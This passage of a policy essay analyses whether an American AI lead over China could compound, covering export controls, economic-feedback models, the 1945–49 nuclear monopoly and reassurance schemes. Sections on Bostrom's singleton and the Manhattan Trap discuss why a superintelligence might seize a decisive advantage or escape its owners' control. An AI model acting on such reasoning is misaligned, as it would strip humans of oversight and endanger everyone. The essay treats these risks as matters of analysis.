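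Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and closing gaps in export controls could extend the American lead from "at least several months" to between 12 and 24 months. It has an obvious interest in both policies, which would hold back its competitors. A 12-month lead is still plausible because, by the rough formula above, a follower with a tenth of the compute and no help from distillation would be about a year behind. A 24-month lead would require the compute gap to grow to a hundredfold, or the leader's methods to improve faster than the follower's as well. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the period after that, when China may make better chips of its own.

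Finally, the leader could protect its AI by using it to find security flaws. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A developer that searched its own systems this way could repair many weaknesses before rivals had a model good enough to find them. But it would have to work quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before the repairs reached users. AI-assisted security would also do little to stop a trusted employee who decided to help another government.

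## Economic feedback: whether a lead compounds

A rival that matches the leader's AI within a few months can still fall behind economically. The leader may already use AI in more offices and factories, and own more chips to run it. The extra output can then pay for more chips and research, which improve the AI and raise output again. A small early lead will grow for years if this loop is strong enough; otherwise, other countries will close the gap by copying and investing.

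### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would have to triple in size relative to other countries to produce as much as all of them combined. If it grew at a rate of g a year and the rest of the world at f, this would take

years = ln 3 / ln((1 + g)/(1 + f))

| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader produces half of world output | Years until it produces 90% |
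|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 27 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |

The first row uses a result from RAND simulations covering 2025 to 2045, which are not meant as predictions. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a world of autonomous AI agents with one of narrower AI tools. The simulations suggested that agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. No large economy has grown at anything near 30% a year.

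In every row, the difference in growth has to last for years. If the leader began to grow at 30% a year and everyone else followed four months later, its share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 26.5%. With a one-year delay, it would reach just under 30%. A lead of a few months in AI models therefore does not let a country outgrow the world unless other countries take much longer to put equally good models to use, or the gap widens by itself.

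### RAND's model of a widening gap

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would compound. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening it and nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because a country could be far richer than its rivals without being able to conquer them.

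RAND's short introduction to *Decisive Economic Advantage* recalls that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. It adds that two countries can have equally capable AI and still end up with very unequal economies. The model therefore follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- x, the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI;
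- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI;
- h, the gap in hardware for running AI.

Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and a small value is roughly a percentage. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

dx/dt = λx · x + β · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ · x + λz · z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ · y + λh · h

- λx, λz and λh measure how each gap changes by itself. A value of −0.14 means that the gap halves in five years.
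- β measures how much an economy improves its technology by using AI more widely and learning from the experience.
- ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use.
- τ measures how strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back.
- μ measures how much of the gap in income per person, y, turns into extra hardware.

The term min(z, h) means that a country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

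#### Three ways for a gap to grow

The simplest way for a lead to compound is for λx to be above zero, so that a technology gap causes itself to widen, as it might during a software intelligence explosion.

Even if λx is negative, the gap can grow through what Sytsma calls a flywheel between technology and deployment. With plenty of hardware, this happens when

β · ρ > λx · λz

Suppose the leader has 10% better technology and uses AI 10% more widely. Without feedback, each gap would halve in five years, shrinking by about 1.4 percentage points in the first year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, feedback adds one point to each gap, so both gaps still close. If β and ρ are both 0.2, it adds two points, so both gaps grow. Moving from one case to the other doesn't require a single jump in AI capability, so a government could do so without noticing.

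When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull ahead by spending its extra income on more of it. If investment adjusts quickly to productivity, the gap grows when

β · μ > λx · (λh + μ)

The table shows how large β has to be if λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.2.

| μ | Spending on AI hardware it represents, as a share of output | Smallest β at which the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.79 |
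| 0.1 | 10% | 0.14 |

Sytsma considers values of β only up to 1, so reinvestment alone would not sustain a lead at the lowest rate of spending. In late 2025, the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, or 0.4% of world output. A country would have to devote several times that share of its output to AI hardware before reinvestment alone could sustain its lead. Sytsma compares the highest spending rate he considers to wartime mobilisation.

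### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and let investment respond to productivity quickly or slowly. The table shows how often the economies were on course to converge, and how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

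| Head start | Converging, fast investment | Converging, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. In the remaining runs the gap was on course to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

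These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about 62% of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, so about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing technology a 20% chance should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of about half.

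The upper limit for λx also looks too high. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. The calculation applies while only the leader has automated its AI research, but the model keeps λx constant for 20 years. With λx at 0.5 and no other feedback, a technology gap of 1.5 times grows to 140 times in five years and about 10^26 times in ten, which is impossible. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. The model's conditions for the gap to grow are therefore more useful than the gap sizes and dates it simulates.

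He also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people keep control of it. Where human work remains important, deploying more AI adds less to output, which weakens the feedback. The model includes no alliances and no explicit trade in goods. It also measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a hundredfold American lead would mean only about 25 times China's total output.

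#### Leading in one thing and trailing in another

In every simulation, the leader starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware at once, but the actual contest is more mixed. According to a January 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, American firms often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries under a strategy called "AI Plus".

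Suppose, in Sytsma's equations, that American technology is 20% better but China uses AI 30% more widely. If both countries have enough hardware, β and ρ are 0.3, and each gap would otherwise halve in five years, the American lead in technology disappears in under three years, and China then leads in both technology and adoption. The feedback therefore favours the country with the larger combined advantage, which may not be the one with the best models. However, China might not have enough hardware to benefit, and as Chan told Congress, its AI companies also have far less access to capital than their American competitors.

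#### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's AI progress, its hardware and its ability to reinvest. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy, at medium strength, prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

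| Policy | Technology feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6% | 67% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 14% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. Slower loops pass through factories, chips and investment, where a rival can interfere. Acting earlier also helped. If advances in technology sped up further advances, the strongest version of full-stack denial succeeded about a quarter of the time when it began early, and 12% of the time when it began at a fivefold gap.

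A follower may not be able to carry out such a policy. The United States can restrict China's access to chips because it and its allies control important parts of the supply chain. A country with a fifth of the leader's income would usually have less to withhold, unless it controlled a mineral or machine that the leader could not replace.

### Whether larger economies would grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also worked on the estimates of automated AI research, proposes a different reason for a lead to widen. His argument has three steps:

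1. With AGI and capable robots, an economy can use its output to make more labour, which it cannot do with people.
2. More labour produces more output, which pays for still more labour, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger.
3. A larger economy therefore grows faster than a smaller one and ends up producing almost everything.

Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

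Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose two isolated economies begin with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a limited period of acceleration. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

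If the United States had 25% of world output and the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, those countries would together form the larger economy and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. But Britain never produced much more than a tenth of world output, and a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

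The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson considers a bloc like this the most likely to outgrow the rest of the world, especially if it extended existing controls on AI chips. But its members would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

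### Spillovers, catching up and scarce resources

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing: followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent. Such catch-up growth is common but uneven. In his figures, South Korea's output per person had reached about $47,000 by 2022, close to the American level of $52,000. China's had reached about $19,000 after decades of very fast growth, and India's about $7,000. Copying technology evidently lets some countries catch up but does not guarantee it, and even the successful ones took decades. A follower that needed decades to absorb AGI would not threaten a leader growing at 30% a year.

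AGI might also spread its benefits faster than earlier technologies did. Davidson expects that an American lead in AGI would give the United States abundant cognitive labour, but that most of the world's workers and factories would still be elsewhere. American AI could teach German workers to make advanced robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would build more robots in Germany, and output there would grow along with America's.

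Ownership could reverse part of this. If only one company sold AGI, it could charge monopoly prices. American companies might also use their profits to buy factories abroad, so that output grew in Germany but much of the income went to the United States. The United States would then depend on other governments to respect its companies' property, which they might not do if it seemed about to dominate them.

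A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that leaks would continue, because once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is a good argument about secrets inside a laboratory, but it applies much less to products, because a foreign company can buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent that, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and some of their customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

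Cutting off trade would also damage the leader's own economy, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. The faster a country was already growing, the sooner it would recover. Recovery would take about four years for an economy growing at 30% a year, and about 19 months for one that doubled every year. The leader could instead separate gradually, or threaten a break to obtain a trade deal that preserved its lead.

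Limited physical resources may slow the leader before it dominates. If the United States economy grew at 30% a year for 20 years, it would become 190 times as large. Even if it used a tenth as much electricity for each dollar of output, it would need about 19 times as much as the country generated in 2025, more than twice what the whole world generates today. If power plants, mines or permits could not keep up, growth would slow and followers would have time to close the gap. Davidson accepts that a leader confined to Earth's resources would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that others would then catch up.

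Rivals could also try to hold the leader back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game. In the game's simplest version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage and grow more slowly. Davidson deliberately leaves such interference out of his analysis, so his argument is strongest if rivals don't interfere with a country that is outgrowing them.

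### From output to influence

AGI may not produce the growth that these arguments assume. RAND has suggested that AI's economic effects may take time to appear, as those of earlier transformational technologies did. In an article on AI's economic winners, the Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most just because they lead in frontier models. Labour markets, public finances and access to capital also matter. A country whose workers lose their jobs faster than they find new ones may have fewer customers for what its AI produces.

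CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, makes a similar point about geopolitical power. Neither country would dominate automatically by building AGI first. It would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

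- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AGI does not do what its owners intend;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Sytsma's model covers only the first of these, and the others could strengthen or break the loop. A government that gained influence over the world's information might persuade more countries to adopt its AI, which would increase its sales and give its AI more experience to improve from. A serious loss of control could harm the leader more than its head start had helped. Mass unemployment could lead voters or party officials to slow deployment even while the technology improved. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, and these would also help a leader keep using AGI.

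Stokes doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, though AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. If China cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first, it could gain economic influence even if its models remain behind. Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. China would probably do the same if the United States got it first, and such plans make a lasting lead less likely for either side.

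How much a country can do with its greater wealth depends on how much richer it is. If the leader's economy is five times as large as the follower's and it spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, the follower can match it by spending 15%, which is painful but possible. If the leader's economy is 100 times as large, the follower would have to spend three times its output. It could not compete in conventional weapons, research or aid to allies, although a secure nuclear arsenal might still protect it from invasion.

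## Using a temporary lead to make it permanent

A leader that expects to lose its advantage can use it to stop rivals from catching up. It might deny them chips, sabotage their AI projects or threaten them with war. If this worked, a one-year lead could become permanent. The United States seemed to have such an opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

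### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

Several prominent people wanted the United States to try to make its nuclear monopoly permanent. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell reviews a book on the subject by the political scientist George Quester, who lists people who favoured preventive war, or at least the threat of it. They include the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. Russell wanted to threaten Stalin before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. He would have carried out the threat, because he thought a one-sided nuclear war would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had the bomb.

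*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that some military leaders held similar views. General Orvil Anderson argued in 1947 that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. That December, a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended a new definition of aggression that would let American forces strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman, marked the relevant paragraphs and told him that the decision was political. Truman rejected preventive war and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

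For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Even in May 1949, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy only 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It also concluded that the attacks would leave the Soviet will to fight largely intact and might strengthen it. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American war plans also relied on bomber bases in allied territory such as Britain, so Washington could not ignore the governments that would suffer most from a Soviet counterattack.

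Destroying the Soviet bomb programme would have been easier than defeating the country, but the United States knew little about where the programme's sites were or how far the work had got. In mid-1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. The Soviets could also have rebuilt anything that was destroyed, unless the United States occupied the country or kept bombing it. Quester judged that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to the problem of nuclear weapons.

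The shortage of bombs is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not threaten war, since Stalin probably did not know how few it had. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood, and Gentile similarly mentions the American ideal of never striking the first blow. The reaction to Anderson supports this view. When he publicly recommended preventive war in 1950, the head of the Air Force removed him as commandant of the Air War College, partly because his remarks had frightened the public.

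The United States lacked the means to disarm the Soviet Union before about 1948, which is enough to explain why it did not do so. But its leaders must also have been unwilling to use force or threats to explain why they issued no ultimatum, and probably why they still held back in 1949, when the arsenal was larger. They never had an easy and reliable way to stop the Soviet programme, so their restraint was never seriously tested. It is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if AGI gave it such a way to stop a rival.

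### Why an AI project might act differently

Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a "singleton". This is his term for a single decision-making agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. As he explains in *What is a Singleton?*, a world government is only one example. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, gives three reasons why an AI might act where the United States did not:

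- *Attitude to risk.* Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that simply wanted as many resources as possible might accept slightly better odds than that.
- *Internal coordination.* People who seize power have to worry that some of their allies will then turn on them. A single AI with consistent goals would not have this problem.
- *Cost.* A nuclear attack on Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people. A superintelligence might be able to disarm other states without killing anyone.

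Bostrom recognises exceptions, including AI systems that limit how much they value any outcome and systems that do not try to maximise anything. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, quotes his list.

Only some of this applies to a government that uses an obedient AI. Its leaders would still have ordinary human fears of losing everything, unless they let the AI decide. They would coordinate more easily, because the AI could replace officers who might refuse orders or start a coup. The most important difference is how many people would die if the government acted. Truman had to weigh a Soviet bomb against a war that would have killed millions, while a president who could disable a rival's AI programme without bloodshed would find it much harder to justify doing nothing.

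### Denying rivals the means to catch up

IAPS describes how a state with a large enough lead might lock it in through denial. The state would use one or more of several methods to interfere with its rivals' AI development, and use the time gained to build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage.

| Method | Who controls it | How a rival might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines | The United States and its allies | Smuggle chips, rent data centres abroad or make its own chips |
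| Withholding models and blocking distillation | AI companies | Use fraudulent accounts, steal models or do its own research |
| Sabotaging AI projects | Intelligence services and armed forces | Isolate its systems, keep backups or retaliate |
| Threatening or using military force | Governments | Threaten nuclear retaliation |

The most ambitious plan would combine all of them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. They list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and turning an advantage in AI into a decisive one. If the project had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all seven would be about 21%. Barnett and Scher work for an institute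 that wants to halt frontier AI development, so they are not neutral, but any plan of this kind would face most of the same problems.

#### The case for export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Anthropic makes a detailed case for stricter controls in its essay *2028*:

1. Compute is the most important input to AI.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips, because it lacks the best machines for printing circuits and struggles to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.
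3. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it also finds better algorithms.
4. As AI does more of the research, this advantage compounds into a durable lead.

One study that Anthropic cites estimates that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the rough formula for a follower's lag, China would then be about a year behind if it got no help from distillation. That lag is at the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes for.

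Anthropic says such policies could "lock in" this lead, but a lead of one or two years is not locked in if China can still close it. The essay itself describes the contest as ongoing, with no end point. Anthropic mainly hopes that a longer lead would give democracies some leverage over Beijing and time to set the rules for AI.

#### Whether the controls have worked

So far, the controls appear to have limited China's compute more than the quality of its models. American firms have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some Chinese executives say the chip shortage holds them back, and one said that access to the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

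Chinese companies have also found ways round the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law restricts the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict such access too, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

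An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief concludes that the controls are becoming less effective. It says the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite them, and that they have not reduced China's advantage in putting AI to use. The piece does not explain how it measured the gap, and most published estimates are longer. Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation for the small gap. That may be right, but it makes the case for controls hard to test, because a gap of any size could be read as support for them. A Chinese company training a leading model entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence. If several did so, closing the loopholes would achieve much less.

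#### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics also worry that export controls help China's chipmakers, because companies that cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones instead. If so, controls would reduce China's supply of chips at first but increase it later. Suppose China makes 5 units of compute a year. Without controls, it also imports 25 units a year, and its own production grows by 50% a year. With controls, it imports nothing, but its own production doubles every year.

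| Years after controls begin | China's yearly supply with controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 40 | 42 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 |

In this invented example, the controls help the leader for about three years and harm it afterwards. If imports would also have grown by 50% a year, the controls would help for about six years. So the policy makes more sense for someone who expects AGI soon and thinks the leader could do something lasting with it before China's own chips caught up.

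Anthropic replies that there is little sign that the controls have made China replace foreign chips with its own any faster. China launched its main programmes to develop a chip industry years before the controls, and still cannot make enough advanced chips. The executive who wanted American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If the controls do not change how fast Chinese production grows, they reduce China's supply for as long as they last. This reply is reasonable for the next few years but less convincing over a decade, because building a chip industry takes a long time and early results may be a poor guide to the eventual outcome.

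A rival can also impose its own export controls. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. It suspended the broadest restrictions after a truce in which the United States suspended a recent extension of its own controls. Denying technology to a rival is therefore difficult to sustain when the rival supplies something the leader needs.

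### Who would use the lead

The American government owned the atomic bombs in 1945, but private companies own today's leading AI models. These companies compete with one another and sometimes refuse government requests, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons. A government that wanted to use the companies' lead against a rival would have to buy their help, compel it or take over the companies, and a lead of a few months could run out during a long dispute. The government can restrict chip exports without the AI companies' help, but this reduces American chipmakers' sales.

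*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, replies that the US government could buy what it needs from AI companies. It has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million, and may work more closely with them in future. Rivals may also assume that the companies and the government are already working closely together. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Private ownership may therefore make a lead harder for the government to use without making rivals fear it less.

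*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the more basic argument that a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also be too dangerous to race for. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of other AI systems, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

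Even an obedient superintelligence could threaten the country that built it. Whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country and might be able to stage a coup. This was less of a danger in 1945. KatjaGrace observes that even if the United States could have dominated the world with atomic bombs, no small group within the project that built them could easily have done so.

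These arguments are strong against a race for world domination but weaker against more modest uses of a lead. A government could restrict chip exports or use AI to improve its cyber defences without building a system that could defeat every army.

### Rivals who resist early

A rival that expects the leader to dominate it has a reason to act before the leader can. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader, whose rivals will keep up if spies can steal its work and may attack if they cannot. They see three ways out. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, though Katzke and Futerman consider this inconsistent with the reasons for racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they consider unlikely because large data centres are easy to see. Or a rival might think it could still win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

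Public statements can add to a rival's fears. Amodei has written that democracies might use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the period when the United States had no serious rival. But fear need not lead to war. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by refusing American terms, stealing what it could and building its own bomb, rather than by attacking. Burdette and Demelash also thought war over AGI unlikely. A rival is more likely to resist with espionage, smuggling, export restrictions and a larger programme of its own, all of which would shorten the lead.

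Katzke and Futerman think both sides could avoid this because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which the table shows for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The published table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did and would contradict the paper's description. With the payoffs above, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

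The result depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if the state were more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. A government that is confident of controlling its AI may well see the situation that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it otherwise. If the government cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. An agreement would change its mind only if it brought the risk of China building superintelligence below 10%.

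### Promising not to dominate

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and identify two reasons for rivals to doubt its promise. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to matter today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that the country's leaders, or their intentions, might change.

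A leader's promise is credible only if the leader would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100 and the reputation it would lose by breaking its promise at 30, it would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. Spending money to show good intentions does not solve this, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

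Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to make domination harder or more expensive:

- *Escrow.* The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- *Active shields.* Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could deceive or alter the weapons, and that the United States had few others.
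- *Automatic degradation.* A system could disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

They admit that all three are speculative and far outside normal policy. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it, and the sanctions did return in September 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing the agreement, while a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be stronger than anyone who tried to punish it.

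Modest reassurance might still prevent a war, because rivals would be unsure whether the danger was real. Suppose that a preventive war would do a rival 20 units of harm, that domination would do it 100, and that an attack would certainly remove the danger. The rival should attack if it thinks its chance of being dominated is above 20%. If it sees a 70% chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get one first and a 50% chance that it would use it, these multiply to about a 25% chance of domination. If reassurance lowered the chance of use to 35%, the chance of domination would fall to about 17%, and the rival would do better to wait. Diplomacy, public rules for military AI and a stronger role for Congress in decisions about war might provide that much reassurance.

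Reassurance is also easier if the lead is temporary, because rivals need to trust the leader only until they catch up. Export controls make reassurance harder, because the longer they hold a rival back, the longer it has to rely on the leader's promise and the more reason it has to suspect that the leader intends to stay ahead for good.
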